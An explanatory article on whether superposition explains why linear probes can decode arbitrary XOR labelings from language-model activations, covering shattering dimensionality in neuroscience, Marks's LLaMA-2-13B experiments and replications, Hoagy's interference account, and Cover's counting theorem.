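# Superposition as an explanation of why arbitrary dichotomies can be decoded

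## Features, linear probes and dichotomies

In neural networks, superposition means that a layer represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Researchers proposed the idea to explain why single artificial neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It has since become a candidate explanation for why linear classifiers trained on the internal states of language models can often recover yes-or-no labelings of the input that the model has no evident use for. The standard example is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two unrelated properties, which is true when exactly one of them holds.

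The question matters in practice because researchers often use such classifiers to find out what a model represents. If a classifier can recover almost any labeling, its success on one labeling is weak evidence that the model treats that labeling as meaningful.

### Activations, features and probes

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. A layer of width d turns the input into a list of d numbers, called the activation x. A language model has one activation per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Each activation is a point in a d-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls activation space.

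A feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, such as "this text is in French". The features discussed here are mostly binary, meaning either present or absent. The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions. A feature could be (1) any function of the input, (2) a property that humans can understand, or (3) a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the third, though they admit that it is slightly circular. The choice matters later because under the first definition every XOR automatically counts as a feature.

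A linear probe is a classifier with one weight for each of the d numbers. It computes the weighted sum w·x and outputs "yes" when the sum exceeds a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on activations with known labels, then measure accuracy on held-out activations. The weight vector w is the probe direction. The points where the weighted sum equals the threshold form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a line in a plane, and the probe classifies an activation by which side it falls on. Two groups of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has one group entirely on each side. The idea dates from the early days of artificial neural networks, and *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) describes its equally central role in the study of brain recordings.

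*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) defines a dichotomy as a split of a set of points into two parts. The members of a part need not have anything in common. The points are usually conditions rather than single inputs. Two binary properties, for example, give four conditions, and each may cover thousands of texts. Even if coin tosses decide the labels of the four conditions, a new text inherits the label of its condition, so a probe can decode an arbitrary dichotomy on held-out data. If a coin toss labeled every single text instead, a probe could memorize the labels but could not generalize to new texts.

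### Four points in a plane

If the activation consists of two numbers, one for each of two binary properties A and B, the four conditions sit at the corners of a square: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1).

The conjunction "A and B" is true only at (1,1). The line where the coordinates sum to 1.5 separates that corner from the other three, so a probe that adds the two numbers and checks whether the sum exceeds 1.5 computes AND. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gives OR, which is false only at (0,0).

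XOR is true at (1,0) and (0,1) and false at the other two corners of the square. No line separates these pairs, because each pair forms a diagonal and the diagonals cross at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). If a line had one pair on each side, that midpoint would have to be on both sides. The same result follows from the probe's score, w₁A + w₂B + c, which is positive for "yes". XOR requires w₁ + c and w₂ + c to be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, must be positive. It also requires c and w₁ + w₂ + c to be negative, but these have the same sum. Of the 16 ways to label the corners, only XOR and its negation cannot be separated by a line.

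A linear probe can compute XOR if the third number is 1 when both properties hold and 0 otherwise. This moves the fourth corner from (1,1,0) to (1,1,1), so the four points no longer lie in one plane. The probe can then compute the score A + B − 2(A and B), which is 1 where XOR is true and 0 where it is false. A plane can now produce all 16 labelings.

How far the corner moves doesn't affect whether a separating plane exists, but it strongly affects whether a probe can find that plane and rely on it. If the corner is lifted by 0.01 instead of 1, the best separating plane passes within 0.0025 of all four points, and any noise larger than that will put activations on the wrong side. The salience of a property, meaning how much the activations vary along a direction as the property changes, is therefore separate from its separability.

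### Superposition and interference

In the square each property had a dimension to itself. Superposition is what happens when there are too many features for that. Let b be a list of n zeros and ones that records which features are present in an input, and give each feature i a vector φᵢ of d numbers. Collect these vectors as the columns of a matrix Φ, with d rows and n columns. The activation is

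x = Φb,

which is simply the sum of the vectors of the active features. When n is larger than d, the layer represents its features in superposition. The scheme relies on sparsity: at most s features are active on any one input, and s is small compared with n.

The columns of Φ cannot all be at right angles to one another, since a d-dimensional space has room for only d perpendicular directions. The overlap causes interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest interesting case, three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to each other:

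φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), φ₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The reading for feature 1 is the dot product of φ₁ with the activation. If only feature 2 is active, the activation is φ₂ and the reading is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2. The correct reading is 0, and the error of −1/2 is called interference. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the reading for feature 1 is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 instead of 1. If all three features are active, the vectors cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

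Ivanitskiy and colleagues make the same point with colors. They assign the three vectors to red, green and blue, with brightness as the coefficient, and a dark red lands on the same point of the plane as a medium salmon. If at most two of red, green and blue may be present, every point stands for a single color. Sparsity makes some combinations impossible to represent but keeps the rest distinct.

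The overlaps are large in a plane but shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a dot product of around 0.016 in size, so 40 other active features with random overlaps would shift a reading by about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, which is why a layer might hold far more features than it has neurons.

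They also showed that superposition can arise through training. Their toy models were small networks that compressed synthetic features through a narrow layer and reconstructed them with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. One network had five features of unequal importance and a narrow layer with two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. However, they called it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

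Whether a feature stored in superposition can be decoded depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues store two features in a single number, x = b₁ − b₂. A linear reconstruction of b₁ from x captures only half of b₁'s variance, however rare the features are. But a classifier that predicts b₁ is active when x exceeds 0.5 is wrong only when both features are active, which happens less often as the features become sparser. A linear probe applies such a threshold, which removes much of the interference that degrades linear reconstruction.

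### Shattering dimensionality

Neuroscientists encountered arbitrary decodable labelings before interpretability researchers did. Most neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and following rules, show mixed selectivity, which means they respond to random-looking combinations of what the animal sees, does and expects. The mixing is linear if a neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of the separate variables, and nonlinear otherwise. Neurons that only add up A and B leave the four conditions in a plane, as in the flat square, however many neurons there are. A neuron that responds to a particular combination of A and B lifts a corner of the square out of that plane.

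Shattering dimensionality measures how well arbitrary dichotomies can be decoded. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the accuracy of a linear decoder averaged over all balanced dichotomies, which put half of the conditions on each side. Chance is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. Other versions measure the share of dichotomies that can be decoded.

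The two monkeys learned a task with four images and two contexts, which makes eight conditions. The context determined which images required releasing a button and which led to a reward, and it switched without warning. Eight conditions allow 35 balanced dichotomies. Only three of these correspond to task variables: context, reward value and correct action. There was no reason to expect the brain to represent the other 32. If the eight conditions were at the corners of a cube, with one axis for each task variable, a plane could separate only 7 of the 35.

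The recordings, from 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, looked different. Shortly before an image appeared, when the activity could reflect only the previous trial, shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas. After the image appeared, it rose to 0.88 or 0.89. To check whether noise around a cube could produce such values, Bernardi and colleagues simulated cube-shaped data and tuned it to match other properties of the recordings. Every simulation had a lower shattering dimensionality than the recordings.

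The same paper has a second measure, cross-condition generalization, which tests whether a decoder trained on some conditions still works on conditions it never saw. This distinguishes variables that can merely be decoded from those the representation is organized around. For example, a decoder might be trained to tell the contexts apart on rewarded trials only, then tested on unrewarded ones. After the image appeared, an ordinary decoder could read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but generalization to new conditions was at chance. The two measures need not trade off, since a moderately distorted square lets a decoder separate XOR while A and B keep their regular layout.

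An artificial network in that study is the closest analogue to the language-model case. The researchers trained it on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to classify each digit as odd or even and as larger than four or not. Its last hidden layer had 100 units and a shattering dimensionality of 0.96. A linear decoder could read out nearly all of the 35 groupings of the digits, 33 of which were not used in training. Only parity and size generalized across conditions. Superposition isn't needed to explain this result, because 100 dimensions are ample for separating eight clusters of points.

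Shattering dimensionality is also high in mice performing a different task. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 14,000 neurons from 43 cortical regions of mice that turned a wheel to move an image on a screen. Shattering dimensionality exceeded 90% in every region, including the primary sensory areas.

Mean decoding accuracy across dichotomies can also fall with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques from their first day on a task with an XOR rule: blue squares and green diamonds signalled a reward, and blue diamonds and green squares did not. Early in training, a linear decoder could read color, shape and their XOR from prefrontal activity, and the neurons' selectivity was statistically indistinguishable from random mixing.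 Over the following weeks, mean accuracy across the 35 dichotomies (color, shape and an irrelevant width made eight conditions) fell. Color and shape became harder to decode, but XOR did not. Late in training, selectivity across the population had shifted towards the XOR itself.

So XOR was about equally decodable at the start and end of training, but for different reasons. At first, random mixing made it decodable along with many other labelings, and later it was the variable that the animals had learned. Detecting this change required looking at the other dichotomies and the selectivity of single neurons, because accuracy on XOR stayed about the same.

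### Three claims under one word

The explanation from superposition is similarly ambiguous. Someone who attributes decodable XORs in a language model to superposition may be making any of three claims. All three predict high probe accuracy on an XOR, so telling them apart requires a separate test for each.

One claim is that linear packing alone makes labelings decodable, because the activation is a sum of many nearly perpendicular feature vectors. This claim concerns only storage, x = Φb, with no further processing. Interference makes the stored features harder to read, so the claim needs an argument for why the same overlap would make additional labelings easier to read. It can be tested by comparing the dichotomies that a probe can separate given x with those it can separate given the uncompressed list b. If every dichotomy separable from x is also separable from b, packing is not the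 cause.

Another explanation is that the network computes in superposition. A nonlinear layer acts on the packed features, and its outputs contain conjunctions and other combinations, which supply the extra coordinate that the flat square lacked. Elhage and colleagues gave an early example, a small network that computed the absolute values of its inputs while holding them in superposition. However, Shi and colleagues review a result on sparse Boolean tasks (tasks with true-or-false outputs that depend on few inputs) in which computation is more limited than storage. A layer of width m can store a number of Boolean features that grows exponentially with m, but for the family of tasks studied, a network of that width and fixed depth can compute only on the order of m²/log m of them. Evidence that a layer stores many features therefore does not show how many ANDs or XORs it has computed. A test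 of this explanation would compare what a probe can read before and after the nonlinear step, and would run the same step on features that are not packed to see whether superposition contributes anything beyond the nonlinearity.

The labeling may also have its own column in Φ. Take "the first sentence is negative" and "the second sentence is negative". Their XOR is the property that the tone changes, and a model that predicts text may well have learned to represent that. The probe would then have found an ordinary feature that a researcher happened to describe as an XOR. If any function of the input counts as a feature, the claim that the labeling is a feature is trivially true and doesn't explain why the probe succeeds. Under stricter definitions the claim is empirical, and if it is right, probes should succeed on labelings useful to the model and do worse on contrived ones. A successful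 probe shows only that a linear classifier can read the labeling. A more direct test looks for the feature without using the labels, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. If an entry follows the labeling, researchers can alter the activation along its direction and observe whether the model's output changes accordingly.

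## Arbitrary XORs can be read from language models

In January 2024, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, tried to show that language models do not make arbitrary XORs linearly readable, but found that the model he tested did. His experiment arose from a dispute about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a "truth" direction in a model's activations without using labels. CCS uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer at the end, such as "true" or "false". It subtracts the mean activation for each answer's group of prompts so that the answer word alone cannot determine the result. When researchers at Google DeepMind added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to the prompts, CCS found a direction for the XOR of that word and the answer word.

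A linear method can find such a direction only if some hyperplane separates the XOR, and Marks doubted that one would. Rohin Shah, who had worked on the DeepMind study, thought it plausible. A model with separate directions for A, B and their XOR can compute any true-or-false function of A and B with a weighted sum, which might be useful in later layers. Marks tested a stronger claim than Shah's, that models have a direction for the XOR of every pair of properties. He called this claim RAX, for "representation of arbitrary XORs".

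### Cities, Alice and Bob

Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. His texts were 1,500 statements about which country a city is in and the negation of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then had three binary properties: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true.

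| Text | Alice | Not | True | Alice XOR not | Not XOR true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For each text he took the layer 14 activation at the final token, a list of 5,120 numbers. The final token was always a period, so any information there about the name or the "not" had to come from the model's processing of the earlier words. He trained the probes on 80% of the texts using logistic regression, a standard way to choose a linear classifier's weights, and measured their accuracy on the other 20%. The XOR probes had perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy.

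Marks cared most about the XOR of "Alice" and "not", because it has no natural meaning that would be useful for a model to track. The XOR of "not" and truth is a weaker example because, as the last column of the table shows, it is 1 exactly when the city really is in the named country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A model that has learned some geography may well represent that directly and use it to work out whether the negated sentence is true. Shah raised a related objection to both XORs, that handling negation may require a model to combine other properties with the presence of "not".

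Two variations weaken that objection. In one, Marks put the name at the end and took the activation over the name. In the other, he dropped the cities. Each input was random text generated by the model, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and the two properties were which word appeared in each slot. The probes for the XOR were again perfect or close to it. It is hard to see how a model could use the fact that exactly one of "true" and "banana" is present, and Marks regarded this as his stronger case.

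### Why 75% is the baseline

If the four combinations of properties A and B are equally common, the baseline for a probe's accuracy on A XOR B is 75%, rather than the 50% that guessing gives on a single property. A probe that can read only A and B can still compute A OR B, which matches A XOR B except when both properties hold. If the four combinations sit at the corners of a flat square, no linear probe can do better, because no straight line separates one diagonal pair of corners from the other.

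The figure depends on the balance of the data. If both properties held in only 5% of the texts, the OR probe would score 95%, so even that accuracy would not show that the XOR itself could be decoded. Marks's design avoided this problem because half of the texts had "Alice", half had "not", and the two were independent.

The 75% figure is also a maximum, and a fitted probe can score lower even though a line that reaches 75% exists. On a perfectly balanced flat square, the best fit for logistic regression gives both properties zero weight and assigns every text a probability of one half. A score near 75% does not establish that the XOR is readable, but it doesn't rule out a weak signal.

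In his second experiment with the city statements, Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, by subtracting each group's mean activation. This lowers the highest accuracy a probe could reach if the activations did not represent the XOR separately. Suppose that the activations had only two coordinates, A ("Alice") and B ("not"). Centring would remove B, and all the "Alice" texts would land on the same point whether or not they contained "not". Half of the texts at that point would have a true XOR and half a false one, so no probe could exceed 50% accuracy.

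Suppose there is also a third coordinate that is 1 when the XOR is true and 0 otherwise. Both groups have a mean of 1/2 on it, so after centring it is +1/2 for texts with a true XOR and −1/2 for the others, and a probe can still read it. Marks found that centring made "not" unreadable, as it must, but that probes kept good accuracy on "Alice" XOR "not" and on "not" XOR truth, which an OR probe cannot explain.

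The XOR was nevertheless much less salient than either property. Marks examined the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. "Not" appeared on the first component and the speaker's name on the third, while their XOR began to appear only at about the sixth. The gap matters because an equally salient XOR would make a probe trained on one property less accurate when the other changed.

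### Random weights were not enough

An activation in a middle layer has thousands of dimensions and is the product of many nonlinear steps, so some direction may separate almost any XOR by chance, whatever the network has learned. Marks tested this by shuffling the numbers within each of LLaMA-2-13B's weight arrays, which erases what the model learned in training but preserves many of the statistical properties of its weights.

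Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled network, which is unsurprising because a given word enters the network as the same vector every time, even if the vector is meaningless. But the probe for their XOR did not beat the 75% baseline. Probes could not read truth either, as expected for a network that no longer encodes any geography.

Fabien Roger tried a simpler version in reply. He took vectors whose entries were all +1 or −1 and passed them through ten randomly initialized blocks of ReLU neurons, with connections that also carried each block's input forward unchanged. Each property was a single entry of the input vector. Probes could not read the XOR of two entries when all the entries were independent, but they could when he built the input from many copies of a shorter vector, so that each property appeared many times.

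Repetition may help because it reduces the number of distinct pairs of entries. A vector with 1,000 independent entries has 499,500 pairs, and a random layer mixes traces of all their XORs into its outputs. A few thousand outputs are too few to separate half a million traces. If the vector instead consists of 50 copies of 20 entries, it has only 190 distinct pairs. Roger noted that features in transformers (the type of network behind current language models) are often redundant, though perhaps not as redundant as this would require.

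Together, the two tests are evidence against the idea that any large nonlinear network would show Marks's result. They are weaker evidence about trained networks, because training could supply the redundancy that Roger had to build in by hand. One participant in the discussion also objected that a randomized model shouldn't be expected to form the kind of general-purpose representation that makes many labelings readable. Marks leaned, without much confidence, towards a different explanation, in which a probe adds up weak signals from many features that the model uses.

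### Small samples and partial replications

The first experiment had about 2,400 training texts and 5,120 dimensions. With so few texts, a linear probe can usually memorize the training labels, so only its accuracy on the test set is informative. The positive result is fairly reliable because the near-perfect accuracy was on new texts. The negative result from the shuffled network is less reliable because the network may have had a faint XOR direction that 2,400 texts were too few to find.

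Readers also noticed that some probes on the shuffled network had test accuracies well below 50%, which shouldn't happen if the test set is an independent sample. Marks traced this to how he had split the data. The full dataset is balanced, so any accidental imbalance in the training set leaves the opposite imbalance in the test set. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If the training set contains all five true ones and three of the false ones, a probe may learn to associate "India" with truth. It would then misclassify the two statements left for the test set, which are both false.

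This flaw lowers scores, so it cannot explain the high accuracy on XORs in the trained model. Pairs of statements and negations would not raise them either, because "Alice" XOR "not" has opposite values for a statement and its negation. A probe that had only memorized a city from training would misclassify the other member of the pair.

Marks then repeated the probing with 10,000 inputs. Each consisted of random text from the model, then either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". He ran this mainly to check that the strangely low scores would go away with more data. It did little to strengthen the shuffled-weights control, because probes on the shuffled network were now poor at detecting even whether the text contained "true". The word was no longer at the position from which he took the activation, and the shuffled network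 carried it forward poorly. Failure to read A XOR B is weak evidence when A is barely readable. Marks concluded that a proper control would need clearly readable properties that do not depend on single words.

Another researcher tried to reproduce the main result on an unreleased model, using 100,000 Amazon reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. The two properties were the name and whether the review was positive. Probes for each property scored above 90%, but scores for their XOR varied by layer and reached at most 75%. The researcher reported this with low confidence.

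Sentiment is a noisier property than the presence of a word, so the accuracies to compare against change again. If the name is perfectly readable and sentiment is readable with 90% accuracy, the best probe on a flat arrangement would get about 70% on the XOR, the average of 90% for one name and 50% for the other. Even a perfect XOR direction probably wouldn't give much more than 90%. A result of 75% is at or slightly above what a flat arrangement allows, and far below what Marks found with LLaMA-2-13B. This suggests that XORs of less clear-cut properties may be only weakly readable, if at all.

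Results were also mixed for Pythia-70M, a much smaller model with 70 million parameters. It belongs to Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. Probes beat the 75% baseline only in the last layer and at training step 16,000. The code repository *geometry of truth* documents a follow-up project that extended Marks's software to the Pythia models to track how readable XORs are during training, but it gives no results.

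Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent study, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026), gave a text version of a neuroscience task to two model families from 2024, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. A model saw one of four nonsense words, answered "left" or "right", and received $25, $5 or nothing. The correct answers depended on which of two hidden contexts was in effect, and they all reversed when the context switched without warning.

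Zeng and Wang trained decoders on all 35 balanced dichotomies of the eight conditions defined by context, response and outcome, as Bernardi and colleagues had done with monkeys. Some of these dichotomies are XORs, but they are not arbitrary in Marks's sense. On correct trials, for example, the XOR of context and response identifies which pair of words the current one belongs to, because the words in a pair always share an answer. Their main finding was about abstraction. In sessions where a model worked out the new context from a single error, its activations had a more regular geometry, in which directions for the task variables carried over between conditions. The study applies the neuroscientists' method to newer models but does not settle whether XORs of unrelated properties can be read from them.

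### Interference as the proposed cause

A researcher who posts under the name Hoagy first proposed the superposition explanation in a reply to Marks. He suggested that the model computes A and B but not their XOR, and that it computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present. In a space with many dimensions, even a small difference of this kind is enough for a probe to decode the XOR, if the difference is systematic.

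The idea is easy to put in symbols. Let m₁₀ be the mean activation of texts with A but not B, and define m₀₀, m₀₁ and m₁₁ in the same way. The vector for A is m₁₀ − m₀₀ when B is absent and m₁₁ − m₀₁ when B is present. The difference between the two is

δ = m₁₁ − m₀₁ − m₁₀ + m₀₀.

If δ is zero, the four means form a parallelogram, and no linear probe can separate the XOR, just as in the flat square. If δ points out of the plane of the other three means, the four means no longer lie in one plane, and a linear probe can separate the XOR.

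Hoagy's main example was attention. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each head divides a fixed total of attention among those tokens. If the same head helps to carry both A and B, attending to the token for B leaves less attention for A. For example, if a head puts 0.75 of its attention on the speaker's name in a text without "not" and 0.5 in a text with it, the contribution of "Alice" through that head is a third smaller when "not" is present.

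Shrinking alone is not sufficient. If the vector for "Alice" gets shorter but keeps its direction, the parallelogram becomes a trapezoid, which is still flat and whose diagonals still cross. The direction has to change as well. It will if a second head also carries the name and the "not" doesn't affect that head. Let h₁ and h₂ be the contributions of the name through the two heads, measured relative to "Bob", and let n be 1 when "not" is present. The conditions (h₁, h₂, n) are then

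- Bob without "not": (0, 0, 0)
- Alice without "not": (0.75, 1, 0)
- Bob with "not": (0, 0, 1)
- Alice with "not": (0.5, 1, 1)

The score 16h₁ − 10h₂ + 2n − 1 is +1 for the two middle conditions, where the XOR is true, and −1 for the others. The probe recovers the XOR by comparing how strongly the two heads transmitted the name, although neither head computed an XOR. This comparison requires large weights, which amplify any noise in h₁ and h₂. A probe for the name alone can use a smaller weight, as in 2h₂ − 1.

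Hoagy expected something similar in the MLP layers, though he was less sure of the details. A neuron that helps compute both A and B will be closer to saturation when B is active, so A will change its output by less. He thought this interference persists because allowing it lets models fit more computation into the same number of layers than computing every feature independently would.

This proposal is about computation. If the activation were just a sum of feature vectors, A would contribute the same vector whether or not B was present, and δ would be exactly zero however much the vectors overlapped. The two-head example has a separate dimension for every quantity, so it doesn't require more features than dimensions. Its XOR signal arises because one head does two jobs. Superposition would make such sharing more common, but that doesn't show that superposition is necessary.

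The proposal predicts that the XOR should be readable with only a small margin, because A's vector should be nearly the same with or without B. Marks's principal components fit that prediction. Hoagy pointed out that this is weak support, since a model that had specifically learned to compute XORs would probably also represent them less prominently than the properties themselves. He expected some signal even in small models, and the result from Pythia-70M neither clearly confirms nor refutes this.

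He suggested several better tests. One was to train a network on a small artificial task with a known set of features and no benefit from learning their XORs, then check whether probes can still read the XORs, and whether they become more readable as the number of features grows. Another was to write the weights by hand, which would rule out the network having learned to compute XORs. A third was to disable the neurons and attention heads that matter most for A and see whether A XOR B is still readable. He had less faith in this test because disabling them might destroy a genuine XOR feature or leave part of A intact.

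*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) takes the hand-built approach and offers its constructions as a possible explanation of Marks's observation. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) came close to the first test with a trained network. The network received 100 binary inputs, exactly three of them active at a time, and had to output the AND of every pair using a single layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,000 of them. There are 4,950 pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron, and after training every neuron contributed to every output.

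The network was not trained to compute XOR. Newgas calculated that XOR can still be read linearly from the same neurons, with weights that total about twice as much as those for reading a single input. This fits Hoagy's account, in which a labeling arises as a by-product of other computation and is harder to read than the properties themselves. Newgas's calculation is not quite the test Hoagy described, because a network that computes A AND B has already done the nonlinear part of A XOR B.

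Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, and a similar pattern of readout weights emerged. Roger failed to find XORs after random layers, but the two setups differed. Only three of Newgas's inputs were active at once, whereas every entry in Roger's vectors was always +1 or −1. The frozen layer for which Newgas shows the pattern also had 10,000 neurons, about two for every pair of inputs. Newgas gave each input its own dimension, so the XORs became readable in this network without any superposition in the input.

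## How many labelings a set of points allows

The simplest explanation for decodable XORs is that a probe can usually divide a few points in a space of many dimensions in any way at all, which requires neither superposition nor learning. The probe has one adjustable weight per dimension plus a threshold. Marks's eight conditions, the combinations of "Alice", "not" and truth, sat in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The number of labelings such a set of points allows depends on how the points are arranged as well as how many there are.

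### When every labeling is separable

Every labeling of N points is linearly separable exactly when the points are affinely independent, meaning that none of them lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the others. Three points are affinely independent if they don't all lie on one line, and four if they don't all lie in one plane. Each point after the first adds a dimension to the flat space through the points, so a d-dimensional space can contain at most d + 1 affinely independent points.

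The probe's score for the point xᵢ is w·xᵢ + c. Requiring this score to be +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no" gives N linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and c. If the points are affinely independent, these equations have a solution for every pattern of +1s and −1s, so the probe can produce all 2ᴺ labelings.

If the points are not independent, a weighted average of some of them equals a weighted average of others. If the first group is labeled "yes" and the second "no", the shared point would need a score that is both positive and negative, because the score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores. In the flat square, the two diagonals have the same midpoint, which rules out the XOR labeling. Johann Radon used this argument in 1921 to show that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups that no hyperplane can separate.

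Four averages in thousands of dimensions lie exactly in one plane only if something about the network keeps them there, because almost any small change to one of them would move it out of the plane.

### Cover's count

When N exceeds d + 1, some labelings must fail. Thomas Cover counted the ones that survive in 1965. His theorem is about probes without a threshold, whose hyperplanes pass through the origin, and about points in general position, which here means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of separable labelings is then

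C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1,

where (N−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of N − 1. Nothing else about the positions of the points matters.

Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, outline the proof, which adds the points one at a time. For some labelings of the first N points, a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point. Tilting it slightly one way or the other gives the new point either label, so each of these labelings turns into two. Every other labeling forces the new point's label and remains one. Making a hyperplane pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labelings that double is C(N, d − 1). This gives the recursion

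C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

A single point has two labelings, and the formula follows from there.

Adding a threshold is equivalent to adding a dimension in which every point has the coordinate 1. The sum therefore runs up to d instead of d − 1. Chvátal, Goldsmith and Yang (2013) give the count in this form in *Brains and pseudorandom generators*, as a maximum that no set of N points can exceed. For four points in a plane, the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, the number found for the square.

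Any four points in a plane allow 14 of the 16 labelings if no three share a line, but the layout determines which two are missing. Moving the corner (1,1) of the unit square to (0.2, 0.2) puts it inside the triangle formed by the other three. XOR is then separable, because the coordinates sum to 1 where it is true and to at most 0.4 where it is false. But AND no longer is, because no line can separate a point inside a triangle from all three of its corners.

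The share of labelings that are separable, C(N, d)/2ᴺ, equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is exactly one half at N = 2d, the number of points called Cover's capacity. In high dimensions, the share drops sharply as N passes 2d. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a note from New York University, approximates the share with a normal distribution. For 5,120 dimensions, the approximation gives about 99% at 10,000 points and less than 1% at 10,500. So a layer as wide as the one Marks probed could separate almost any labeling of 10,000 points in general position.

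### Eight conditions

Three binary properties make eight conditions, which have 256 labelings. If the activation has one coordinate for each property, the conditions sit at the corners of a cube. Eight points in general position in three dimensions would allow 2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128 labelings. The cube allows only 104 because its corners are not in general position. The four corners of each face, for example, lie in the same plane.

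| Conditions labeled "yes" | Labelings | Separable on a cube |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 or 6 | 56 | 24 |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 48 |
| 4 | 70 | 14 |
| All | 256 | 104 |

A plane can cut off any single corner of the cube, any two corners that share an edge, or any three corners of the same face. The separable share is smallest for balanced labelings, which put four conditions on each side. Swapping "yes" and "no" leaves the grouping unchanged, so the 70 balanced labelings make 35 dichotomies, of which 7 are separable. Three of these split the cube into opposite faces, one for each property. The other four each put a corner and its three neighbors on one side, as a majority vote of the three properties does. The 28 inseparable dichotomies include the XOR of every pair of properties and the three-way XOR, which is true when an odd number of the properties hold.

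Adding dimensions quickly increases the number of separable labelings, provided the points spread out into the new dimensions. Eight points in general position allow 198 labelings in four dimensions, 240 in five, 254 in six and all 256 in seven. The six-dimensional case is relevant to the dispute about XORs. If the six coordinates are the three properties and their three pairwise XORs, the eight points are in general position, and the only inseparable labelings are the three-way XOR and its negation. A model that made only the pairwise XORs readable, in addition to the properties themselves, would therefore make nearly every other labeling readable too.

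The number of labelings depends on how many dimensions the points span, which can be fewer than seven even in a layer with thousands. If each of the three properties adds a fixed vector to the activation, the eight averages form a cube, possibly a skewed one, that spans only three dimensions. They then allow 104 labelings whether the layer has 3 dimensions or 5,120.

### Fitting labels and decoding a rule

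Cover also asked when the labels on N points determine the label of a new point. The new point is ambiguous if some of the hyperplanes that fit the existing labels put it on one side and some put it on the other. His proof of the count shows that C(N, d − 1) of the C(N, d) separable labelings leave the new point ambiguous, so for a separable labeling picked at random the probability of ambiguity is C(N, d − 1)/C(N, d). This equals 1 whenever N is smaller than d. In high dimensions it stays close to 1 up to the capacity and then falls roughly as d/(N − d). With three training points per dimension, about half of new points are still ambiguous, and with eleven, about a tenth.

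Marks's first experiment had fewer training texts than dimensions, so by this standard every test text was ambiguous, yet his XOR probes labeled almost all of them correctly. Part of the reason must be that texts from the same condition have similar activations. Logistic regression also favors, among the hyperplanes that fit, those that leave a wide margin. Success on new texts therefore shows that the conditions differ consistently along some direction, which having many dimensions doesn't guarantee. The XOR probe failed on the shuffled network, which had just as many dimensions, and this is some evidence that the number of dimensions is not the whole explanation.

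### Why averages are easier to separate than single inputs

To decode a rule on new inputs, a probe has to separate clouds of points, one per condition. Any hyperplane that separates two whole clouds also separates their averages, because the average of a cloud lies within its spread. But a hyperplane that separates the averages may still cut through the clouds. Eight averages span at most seven dimensions, while a probe on single texts also has to handle everything else that varies from text to text.

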